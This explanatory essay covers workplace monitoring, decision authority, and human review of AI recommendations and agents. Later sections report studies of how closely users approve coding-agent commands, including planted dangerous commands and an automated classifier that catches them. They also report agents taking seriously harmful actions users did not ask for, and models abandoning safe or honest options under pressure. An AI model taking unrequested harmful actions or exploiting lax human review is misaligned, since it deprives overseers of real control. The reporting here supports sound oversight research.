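Both reports rest on anonymous sources, and neither shows that anyone lost a job because of what a model found. But they point to a use of monitoring that has no close parallel in the packaging company, where the head of sales wants to know whether her managers give away margin. A president may want to know whether officials are loyal, while the legislature and the courts want officials to apply the law no matter who is in office. Civil service protections exist partly to keep whoever can fire officials from settling that conflict, and they developed when no one could read everyone's messages.

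In a more recent Australian case, software kept a decision away from officials. A 2022 change in the law let them consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the computer system went on cancelling them as before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that officials told the office in November 2024 of cancellations that might be unlawful. The government had paused another type of cancellation that September, after 45 job seekers lost their payments automatically. The system used ordinary fixed rules, as Robodebt had, and parliament's decision to restore discretion had no effect until somebody changed the code.

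### Discretion, consistency and accountability

The argument for consistency is stronger in government than in a firm. Two families with the same income have a right to the same benefit, but nobody thinks two customers have a right to the same discount, and a customer who dislikes the packaging company's prices can buy elsewhere. Discretion also lets an official favour people who resemble her or belong to her party. Voters can remove the minister but not the official, so the minister needs some control over what officials do in her name.

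The experiments do not refute this, because none of them concerned anyone's legal entitlements. In India and Paraguay officials chose where to direct attention, and in Punjab they chose how to buy paper. Local knowledge is valuable in such choices, and equal treatment matters less. A government could sensibly give an inspector more freedom over which factory to visit than over how large a fine to impose.

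Robodebt and the Dutch case are also weaker arguments for discretion than they first appear. The Australian software applied its rule consistently, but the rule was not the one in the statute. Compliance officers had applied the statute more consistently by finding out what people had actually earned in each fortnight. They used their judgement to establish the facts, and someone who wants strict rules about what a given income entitles people to can still want a person to check the income. Only in the Dutch case did officials lack the discretion to depart from a rule, since they usually had the facts but could not respond in proportion to them.

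An error of law in software harms everyone the software covers, not just the people whose files one caseworker handles. In principle, software is easier to fix, since one correction repairs every case, but that correction may not happen. The Australian tribunals ruled on one debt at a time, their first-instance decisions were not routinely published, and the agency could lose a case and leave the program unchanged. The commission recommended publishing significant decisions and bringing them to the department head's attention.

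If software can read case files cheaply, an agency could also pursue consistency by leaving decisions with its caseworkers and having the software compare similar files afterwards. If one office refuses 40% of similar claims and another refuses 15%, reviewers can look into both, and claimants can get a fresh decision. The comparison would also identify a program whose decisions the tribunals keep overturning. This is close to what Bandiera and her co-authors recommend for procurement, but it depends on the minister not using the software to dictate decisions in advance.

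Inside a firm, managers can take back the decision rights they give to subordinates. In a government agency, a legislature can reserve a decision by statute to a caseworker or a tribunal, specify when a minister may see the files, and let a claimant go to court if the minister intervenes too early. Because this formal authority is slow to change, agencies are hard to reform, but they can also promise officials that superiors will not take over their decisions, which most firms cannot do.

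## How do people respond to being watched all the time?

A caseworker who knows that software will read her files may write less in them, or write what she thinks the software looks for. A salesperson can similarly steer a recorded call. Monitoring therefore shows headquarters how people behave when they know they are being monitored, which may differ from how they behaved before.

### Working for the count

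Suppose a company's software counts the quotes each regional manager sends, and the company pays a bonus for them. The company has no count of the managers' visits to customers' plants, where they hear about problems such as broken machines. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how large the bonus should be in such a case.

Let an extra hour on quotes be worth $60 to the company and an extra hour of visits $100. The manager makes some visits without extra pay, because he likes them or takes pride in them, but each additional hour he spends on quotes takes a fraction k of an hour away from visits. If the company can measure his work on quotes perfectly, the best bonus per hour is

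$60 − k × $100

If k is one half, the company should pay the manager a bonus of $10 an hour for quotes. If k is 0.6, it should pay him no bonus for quotes, even though it can count them without error, and above 0.6 any bonus does harm. When the count is inaccurate, the best bonus is smaller than the formula gives, because the manager wants compensation for the risk that an error will cost him money. Better software removes that risk, but the company still shouldn't pay a bonus of $60 an hour while nobody can measure the visits.

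In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, the employee doesn't mind which task he does, so even a tiny reward for one makes him drop the other. If the neglected task is essential, a fixed wage is best. They compared this with a dispute over tying teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity, and one teacher in South Carolina had already given pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

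The argument also applies to how much freedom an employee has, because an employer can protect a task it can't measure by paying less for competing tasks or by forbidding them. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore expected the strictest rules where results are hardest to measure, and more freedom for a salesperson on commission than for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. They also showed that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. The packaging company could have one person send quotes for a bonus while another visits plants on a salary. But the person setting the discount would then not know about the broken machine, so headquarters would have less reason to leave the discount to him.

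A large Chinese medical-device company ran into the measurement problem when it pushed staff to use AI. In March 2025 it gave about 5,000 employees an internal assistant, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated ones. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text of the queries. The rule brought in new users, including 31.2% of employees in April alone. But 12% of users stopped at exactly 200 queries, activity surged at the end of each month, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

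In July the company halved the target, but its branches told their staff at different times, and 15 of them enforced the old target until at least December. Gong and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the effect of the change. Employees submitted 30% fewer queries, and about 90% of the drop came from repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Branches were not randomly assigned to switch early or late, but sales in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change. The system had stored every query in full, but headquarters had not looked at them before it lowered the target in response to complaints from branches.

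### What people keep from the boss

Employees also hide improvements that would help the company. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a phone factory in southern China where managers could see across floors as long as several football fields and workers wore hats coloured by rank. He placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines for a month as ordinary operators. The students found that operators knew better methods than the official one and hid them from managers. Engineers wanted data before they would accept an improvement, and operators who repeated the same tasks 2,400 times a shift had neither the data nor the time to argue.

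When Bernstein returned, an operator remarked to one of his students that the line would be much more productive with curtains around it. He tried this on two of about sixteen lines, chosen at random, for five months. Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free devices an hour, or 11%, while the other lines stayed at about 218. Operators credited the privacy, which let them fix problems as they arose, try out ideas before having to explain them, and work without interruptions. The gain probably did not come from workers feeling that researchers were studying them, because the night shift also improved, and its workers thought the curtains were there for the day shift.

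The experiment covered only two lines in one factory. Their output was easy to count, which helps explain the result. The company's systems still recorded each line's output and defects hourly, so managers could verify the work even though they could no longer watch how the operators did it. A camera with software that recognizes unofficial methods would let managers see how the operators work again.

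Aghion and Tirole derived a condition for when a subordinate will share what he knows. Suppose that, before he and his boss look for the best project, he can tell her something that makes her own search cheaper, such as which projects are worth examining. She will then find the answer more often. When she does, he gets βb on average, where β measures how well her choice suits him. If she had found nothing, he would have got eb, where e is his own chance of finding the answer. So a small increase in her chance of finding the answer changes his payoff in proportion to

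(β − e) × b

A worker shares his knowledge only if β is greater than e, the probability that he finds the answer himself. If β is 0.8, a technician who finds the answer 90% of the time does not share his knowledge, but a newcomer who finds it 40% of the time does.

Aghion and Tirole's condition, though not written about AI, applies fairly directly to a company that records its technicians' repairs to train or guide an AI system. The system makes it easier for the boss to find answers without the technician. The best technicians have the highest e, so the people whose know-how is most worth copying have the least reason to share it. Their β may also fall if they suspect that the company, once it has their know-how, will prefer to employ fewer of them.

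A company may record its technicians' work without their consent, but a skilled technician can still write only "replaced part, tested" in his notes and discuss the difficult cases with colleagues in the van. The AI system would then learn mostly from less skilled technicians.

Formal authority can give experts a reason to share what they know. In the model, an expert whom the boss cannot overrule gains when the boss knows more, because the expert can use the boss's answer when he has none and ignore it otherwise. A company might therefore get more know-how from its technicians by guaranteeing that they, and not the system, decide how to repair a machine. The technicians would have to believe that the guarantee would last after the system had learned what they know. However, if sharing takes some effort and the parties' interests are close, an expert with formal authority who nearly always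 has the answer may not bother to share it, while a subordinate would.

Employees also use AI less when others can see how much they rely on it. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted items into categories and could follow an AI system's recommendations. Workers relied on the AI 14% less, and got fewer answers right, if they knew that a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on it. The specialist could see their accuracy too, so they apparently cared more about not looking dependent on AI than about looking competent.

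### Control as a sign of distrust

An employee may also resent the control itself. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a game. An agent with 120 points decided how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. The principal could first set a minimum or leave the choice to the agent, who stated what he would give in each case.

When the principal could impose a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 if she left them free and 17.5 if she imposed it. Most agents gave less under control, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 forced selfish agents to give enough to make up for what the others withheld. The principal did worst with weak control because it offended willing agents and got little more from unwilling ones.

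The game is a better model of a rule such as the cap on discounts than of a digest of phone calls, because the principal restricted the agent's choice rather than just watching him. The effect may also be smaller than it first appeared. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the game with 476 people, using the lower minimums, and found that the hidden costs existed but were usually too small to make control unprofitable.

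### When software does the judging

People may respond differently when a program checks their work than when a person does. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 pictures. Each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar. Half the workers knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the other half knew that a graduate student would.

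Workers whom ChatGPT would grade wrote longer captions than workers whom people would grade (251 characters against 229), but spent less time on each. They pasted in text for 20.1% of captions, against 10.4% for the other group, which suggests that more of them got help from AI or elsewhere. ChatGPT gave their captions lower marks, averaging 6.05 out of 9 against 6.32. Human graders gave them slightly higher marks because they favoured long captions. Among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders preferred those written for human graders, by between 12% and 21% of a standard deviation.

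The bonus went to the top 30% under either grader, so the workers had no reason to think it would be easier to win with ChatGPT grading. They reported less pleasure at a high score from ChatGPT. The differences are modest, and Almog and colleagues ran the experiment in November 2024 with strangers who were doing a short job and had no boss to impress. But grading cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the graduate students. Many companies would accept somewhat poorer work for that saving, especially as they might never notice the decline.

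People may also accept harsh treatment more easily from software. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), AI managers scored people's work lower than the workers expected and paid them 40% less than human managers did, but the workers stayed as motivated as before. The researchers expect this to end once AI management starts to feel like coercion, but a short experiment cannot show how long that would take in a permanent job.

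Other research has found that people view electronic surveillance more negatively than surveillance by humans. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) suggests that employers should explain their rules openly, so that staff see the software as replacing a human checker rather than adding another. The packaging company would find it hard to argue this truthfully, since nobody listened to its managers' calls before.

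### Average effects, and cases where monitoring helped

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 separate samples of workers and experimental subjects. The correlation between monitoring and performance was practically zero (−0.01), whereas an earlier meta-analysis had found that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (0.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more misbehaviour at work, such as loafing or wasting resources (0.09). A correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation between people, so these effects are small, though Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies understate them.

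An average effect near zero can combine gains in some workplaces with losses in others. The restaurants gained from software that caught servers stealing, and everyone there already knew that theft was wrong. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) found that performance did not improve when employers monitored without a stated purpose, and that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively.

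People's responses also depend on the type of work. Aruna Ranganathan and Alan Benson studied an Indian garment factory that began counting each worker's output in real time. They reported in 2020 that productivity rose among workers on simple garments and fell among those on complex ones, because a count of pieces captures simple work better. This is what one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, even though the workers' reactions had more to do with pride than with pay.

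Frequent checks can also improve work that is harder to count. In two field studies, *The Invisible Eye* examined how often supervisors used electronic monitoring to assess their staff. In the first, employees whose assessments came closer together handled calls better. This may be because supervisors assessed their best staff more often, but the result suggests that some people benefit from feedback. The head of sales could give her managers feedback without taking over any of their decisions.

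Records can also protect employees from their superiors. Emilio Castilla studied performance-related pay for almost 9,000 employees of a large private company in the United States. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born abroad had been getting smaller rewards than white American-born men with the same scores, job and manager. Castilla reported in 2015 that the gap narrowed after senior management began to hold managers accountable for their pay decisions and make those decisions more visible. Managers kept the right to award pay, but the company now monitored them and they had to be able to explain their decisions.

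A record can also clear someone of blame. If a customer claims that the regional manager promised free repairs, a transcript can show that he didn't. *Digital Surveillance* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), draws on 122 studies and interviews with experts and advocates. GAO found that monitoring can make workers feel safer, but it can also raise stress, and the pressure to work faster can cause injuries. Some tools use flawed benchmarks or miss part of a person's job, which can lead to lower pay, discipline or dismissal. Software that only tracks calls might make a manager look idle when he spends his afternoons visiting plants, and he would need a boss who knew about the visits.

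### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. A company in the EU therefore may not use software that infers anger from its salespeople's voices. The European Commission interprets the ban as not covering software that infers anger from the words they type.

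The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data about them when they are neither working nor offering to work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. These rules move a decision right from software to people, but they don't apply to the packaging company's salespeople, who work for an ordinary employer.

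American federal law covers much less. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act limits secret interception of communications but does not cover most monitoring, including software that logs keystrokes, tracks location or scores productivity, according to Biometric Update's *Digital surveillance tools are reshaping workplace privacy, GAO warns*. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew or paused federal guidance on reducing the harm from such tools. State laws vary widely.

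California has gone further than most, with new privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026. They apply to larger businesses and cover employees, who count as consumers under the state's privacy law. A business must assess the privacy risks before it uses software to infer employees' performance from systematic observation. From January 2027, a business that lets software decide matters such as pay, promotion or dismissal must tell the people affected in advance, explain the decision if they ask, and in most cases let them opt out or appeal to a human. These later duties do not apply if a person who understands the software's output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision. A head of sales who reads a digest of her managers' calls and then decides their bonuses herself would not have to offer them an appeal.

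## Who really decides when an AI system recommends and a person signs?

California lets a business skip the appeal if a person who understands the software's output reviews it and can change the decision. This protects employees only if the reviewer actually studies the case, and the signature looks the same whether or not she does. Someone who approves an AI system's recommendations has formal authority, like the head of sales, while the system is in the position of her better-informed regional manager.

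### Seventy-two seconds a case

Suppose a benefits officer has to approve or reject 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. A proper check, in which she opens the file and compares the documents, takes 12 minutes, so she can check at most 40 cases a day, or 10%. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong. If she picks her 40 files at random, she can expect to find about two of those and sign the other 18.

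Like the head of sales with her sixty requests, the officer is sensible to sign the rest without checking them, because an unchecked recommendation is still right 95% of the time. Dividing her time evenly wouldn't help much, because 72 seconds a case is only long enough to read the summary, which the same system wrote. Checking every file properly would take ten officers. The manager who sets her quota at 400 cases has therefore decided that the system will settle nine in ten, although the officer signs them all.

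A deadline has a similar effect, because in Aghion and Tirole's model each day of checking delays the profit. Suppose a boss receives a proposal for a product that has T days left before a rival makes it obsolete. If she signs at once, she expects αB a day. If she spends a day checking, she gives that up for a chance of finding her best project, which would earn an extra (1 − α)B on each remaining day. Let h(t) be her chance per day of finding it after t days of looking. Leaving out interest, she should go on checking as long as

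h(t) × (1 − α) × (T − t) > α

Suppose the person signing trusts the proposal at α = 0.8 and has a 50% chance of finding the best project within ten days, with each further day adding less (h(t) = 1/(t + 10)). If the product has 90 days left, she should check for up to ten days. If it has 60, she should stop after four, which lowers her chance of finding the best project to 29%. With 40 days or fewer, she should sign without checking. If α were 0.5, she should check for up to 25 of the 60 days.

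Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose project doesn't suit the boss may hold it back until the boss has little time to examine it, though a late proposal might make the boss suspicious. Software has no such motive, but the team that schedules its output might if, for example, the agency judges the team by how many cases it clears.

### Who should have the last word

The approver also checks less when she expects the system to be right. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to study this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Their principal does no searching herself. Her AI system learns every project's value with probability E, at no extra cost, and then picks the project that suits her best. Her employee has his own favourite project and learns the values with probability e if he makes the effort.

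One of their examples is hiring. Software that reads CVs can apply the company's criteria consistently, while a hiring manager can notice things that aren't in the CV but may also discriminate. The principal has to choose which of them makes the final decision. Her expected payoffs are those of the boss in the original model, without the cost of searching, and the employee's effort follows the same conditions as before. The system should decide if E is at least α. Otherwise, the principal has to weigh the system's better choices against the employee effort she would lose.

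For example, let B = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, so the employee's favourite is worth 90% as much to the company as its own, and the company's favourite is worth half as much to him as his own. Suppose finding his favourite is worth b = 0.5 to him, and a search that succeeds with probability e costs him e²/2. Without the system, he finds his favourite half the time and the company earns 0.45. With a system of E = 0.6, the company earns 0.67 if the system decides and 0.71 if he does. He searches harder when he decides, finding his favourite 35% of the time instead of 20%, partly because he wants to avoid the system's choice. The company earns more by letting him decide until E reaches 0.875.

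Now suppose he cares twice as much about the outcome, with b = 1. On his own he would always find the answer, and the company would earn 0.90. If he has the same system and makes the final decision, he finds the answer only 70% of the time, and the company earns 0.81. The company would do better without the system unless E were above about 0.89, in which case it should let the system decide.

This is why Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may prefer a less reliable system than the best available one. They describe an "antagonistic AI", which a company deliberately biases towards options the employee dislikes so that he works harder to find his own. Like Ide and Talamàs's model, though, their basic model leaves out wrong answers that look right. They also leave out pay, and a company could reward its reviewers for finding mistakes instead of buying a worse system.

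### Recruiters with a good system and a weaker one

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI system makes people less careful. He paid 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with a system that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was, practised on 12 applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

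Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system and followed the recommendations more often. They also did worse on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Most of this difference came from more experienced recruiters, who did well with the weaker system but badly with the better ones, whose advice they were more willing to reject.

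Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew a different lesson from the same results. By his reading of the tables, recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The better system alone would have been right 85% of the time. So recruiters who had it must have overridden at least ten correct recommendations per 100 applications, even if they never corrected a wrong one. Collins thinks the company should have taken the recruiters off the task.

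A rough calculation supports him. If a recruiter who is right 72% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the recruiter is right in only 31% of the disagreements. If the system is right 75% of the time, she is right in 46% of them. An average recruiter should therefore accept either system's recommendation unless she has information it lacks or is much surer than usual. The recruiters had little chance of having more information, because they saw only the application.

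Collins also doubts that the gap between the two groups would appear again. The descriptions recruiters read of their systems differed in several words and in the accuracy figure, and the difference in the confidence score was only just statistically significant. He is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort. If he is right, the better system did make recruiters less attentive, but this did little harm because their attention wasn't improving the decisions much.

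### Managers and judges who overruled a score

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could get information about applicants that the software lacked. Fifteen companies introduced an online test that rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Managers also interviewed applicants and could still hire whom they liked. New employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer after the companies introduced the test.

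Managers often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers choosing from similar pools of applicants, those who made more of these exceptions hired employees who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the exceptions had reflected something useful learned in interviews. Green applicants whom managers had passed over and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow ones chosen first. Employers care about more than length of stay, but turnover is expensive in such jobs. These are averages, so a few managers may have had good reasons for their exceptions.

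Since the early 2000s, Virginia has given judges a score that predicts whether people convicted of non-violent felonies, such as drug offences and theft, will offend again. Low scorers are meant to avoid prison, but judges have overruled the score in some cases. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the score led judges to give high scorers longer sentences and low scorers shorter ones. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

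Age is part of the explanation. Young defendants get high scores because young people reoffend more, but judges were systematically lenient with them, since courts have long considered the young less to blame. If judges had fully followed the recommendations, young defendants would have been more likely to go to prison. These overrides look like errors if the only goal is to predict crime, but they look useful if a sentence should also reflect blame, which the score was never designed to measure.

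The hiring managers and the state's judges therefore need different treatment. The managers wanted roughly what the test predicted, so their companies could have limited exceptions and lost little. If the legislature had made the risk score binding, it would have changed the purpose of sentencing as well as its accuracy. In the authority model, α is low for the score if the principal cares about blame, even if the score predicts reoffending well.

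### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and the user may have to approve each one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

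Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a less favorable view, emphasizing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Both readings fit the data, since even experienced users don't interrupt about 91% of turns. The figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

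In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. These interruptions are the most likely to be useful overrides, because the user had information that the agent lacked, as the regional manager did about the broken machine. The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In the model's terms, these questions directed the principal's attention to where it was worth most, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

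Approving single steps seems to work much worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to run a command. To test how carefully people review these requests, the company had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do a coding task, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that it allowed.

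The testers weren't risking their own code, and people may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also sells the automated check as part of the product. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which of the two to use, and a model graded the harm. Still, the gap in the experiment is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

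Yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Reviewing a plan means choosing a direction, which the user often knows more about than the agent does. She also sees few plans, whereas she can get hundreds of requests a day to run commands, nearly all of them harmless. A company that wants its staff to keep real authority over an agent would probably do better to ask them for a few large decisions than for many small ones.

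In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The user can still switch back or stop the agent, so she keeps formal authority. In practice, the decision on each command passes to a classifier that Anthropic built.

People may also check an agent's finished work less carefully over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

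This pattern could reflect rubber-stamping or a sensible response to better code, since reviewers who find fewer mistakes have less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which used the same reviews, also found a rise in approvals but no significant decline in the variety of reviewers' vocabulary, their technical detail or their constructive suggestions. A company could find out which explanation applies to its own reviewers by planting known mistakes in the code, as Anthropic did with commands.

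### Choosing from somebody else's list

An approver can examine every option offered carefully and still not control the outcome. Suppose the packaging company's software offers the head of sales three deals for a customer: an 8% discount, a 10% discount with a service contract, or a lease. She studies all three and picks the lease. The best deal would have been a cheap repair to the customer's old machine and a new machine next year, but the software didn't list it. The company's records show that she chose freely and followed no recommendation.

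Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign the decision. Managers short of time and attention use AI to sort cases, suggest actions and condense long documents, and each task determines what they see before they decide. A language model also goes beyond supplying a prediction as one input to a decision. It proposes an action with a plausible justification, which takes effort to argue against. Counting overrides would not reveal this kind of control, because managers can only reject what the system shows them.

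The system's list may also reflect priorities that nobody in the company chose. Park gave language models 20 business decisions with two options each. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. In each decision, one option fit the values vendors train into their models, such as safety and honesty, while the other served aims such as profit. Park presented each decision 50 times in neutral terms and 50 more times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as an impending bankruptcy.

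Park isolated the effect of the vendor's later training by comparing versions of Meta's Llama model with and without it. The version without it favoured the safer or more honest kind of option in 10 of the 20 decisions, and pressure reversed that preference in 67% of the tests on those decisions. The version with it favoured that kind of option in 19 decisions, and pressure reversed the preference in only 9% of tests. Pressure reversed a small OpenAI model's preference in 25% of tests and a small Anthropic model's in one test out of 60. When Park asked the two Llama versions to rank the groups affected by a decision, the version without the later training put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. With the training, those figures were 28% and 42%.

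Many food companies would want a system that strongly recommends finding the source of the contamination. The experiment involved no managers, so it doesn't show how often they would accept the advice, and the newest models may behave differently. But a manager who asks a model to rank her options also gets a ranking of the interests those options serve. She can correct for this only if she knows about it, for instance by asking models from two vendors or writing down her own options before she sees the system's.

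Aghion and Tirole suggest that another way to find out who has real authority is to see whom people try to win over. Job applicants already try to win over software. Dell'Acqua mentions websites that test a CV against common screening systems so that the applicant can revise it before sending it. An applicant who does this evidently thinks that the software, or whoever configured it, determines whether a recruiter sees her name. If the packaging company's salespeople began to word their requests to suit the software instead of the head of sales, that would be better evidence of who has real authority than her signature.

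### When the score counts as the decision

Courts also sometimes look beyond who signed. Aghion and Tirole noted that some legal specialists wanted liability to depend on real authority. A parent company with few subsidiaries would then bear more responsibility for what they do, because it has time to look into each one. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied similar reasoning to an automated score in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

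SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a loan to a person with a poor score, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The case depended on whether SCHUFA had made such a decision.

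The court held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law, because if the bank's refusal were the only decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the judgment, an agency may produce such a score only if one of the GDPR's exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorizes it with suitable safeguards.

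The judgment treats the party whose figure settles the outcome as the decision-maker, even if someone at the bank signs the letter. It doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score to count as drawing on it strongly. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score would struggle to show that its staff decide, while one that lends to a third of them after reading their files has a much better case. Lenders and agencies that want a score to remain advice therefore have a reason to encourage overrides, whether or not the overrides improve decisions. The managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study overruled their hiring test often enough to show that they were in charge, and their companies got worse employees as a result.

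## Who controls an AI system once an organization has deployed it?

A company that runs its own AI agent knows more about it than a bank knows about a SCHUFA credit score, because the company chooses many of the agent's settings. But several departments make those choices, and the vendor controls some of the settings.

Suppose the packaging company sells spare parts online and gets 2,000 refund requests a week, averaging $60 each. It sets up a refund agent on a model rented from a vendor. The agent reads the customer's message and looks up the order. It then pays a refund, offers store credit, refuses, or passes the case to a person. The table lists the controls over the agent.

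| Control | What it means for the refund agent | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and goals | The refund policy, and whether to put savings or customers' goodwill first | Customer service, the business unit concerned |
| Access and spending limits | Which records it can read and how much it can pay out | Central technology team, with finance |
| Escalation thresholds | Which requests go to a person | Customer service, within limits that top management sets |
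| Logs | The record of every request and payment | Central technology team |
| Stopping | Switching it off, or cutting its access to payments | Customer service, technology team or vendor |
| Underlying model | How it reads a message and what it does when the instructions are silent | Vendor |

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Its main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents. One NZ's business units define what each agent is for, a central team supplies the data and builds the agents, and top management decides how much risk to accept. Every agent has a named business owner who answers for its results.

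One NZ's chief financial officer owned its agent for reconciling accounts, but a finance specialist in the central team developed it and looked after it day to day. The chief financial officer had formal authority over the agent, while the specialist probably had much of the real authority. The study relies on what executives reported, and One NZ approved the material about itself, so control may be less neatly divided in practice.

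### Instructions, access and limits

The agent's instructions are ordinary text that the company's software sends to the model with every request. Suppose the head of customer service adds a sentence telling the agent to offer store credit before cash. If the agent approves 1,400 refund requests a week and a quarter of those customers accept credit, the company keeps $21,000 a week in cash. The agent applies the rule to every customer from the next message on, whereas the thirty clerks who used to handle refunds would have needed time to learn it, and some would have skipped it when a customer sounded upset.

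*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that an agent has no ambitions of its own and is therefore "a perfect instrument" for whoever sets its goal, its permitted actions and the data it consults. Engineers, purchasing staff and the vendor's default settings often determine these, but a company's list of decision rights seldom covers such choices. For example, an engineer may have a refund agent check the warehouse's inspection record before it pays. If the warehouse marks most returned parts "no fault found", it now decides most refunds, although nobody gave it that right.

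Shariff recommends that companies document these choices as they would any other decision right, and that someone outside the technology department audit them. He is an independent researcher and has not yet tested his method for measuring hidden authority, but the warehouse example does not depend on that method.

Cheap monitoring tends to shift control of an AI system's instructions to senior managers. A chief operating officer never had time to study how thirty clerks worded their offers. Software can now show her how many customers accepted credit only after asking for cash twice, and she can rewrite the refund agent's instructions herself. Unlike a regional manager, the agent works just as well after a hundred corrections, so she has less reason to hold back. But if she keeps overruling the customer service staff, who know why people return parts, they may stop suggesting better instructions.

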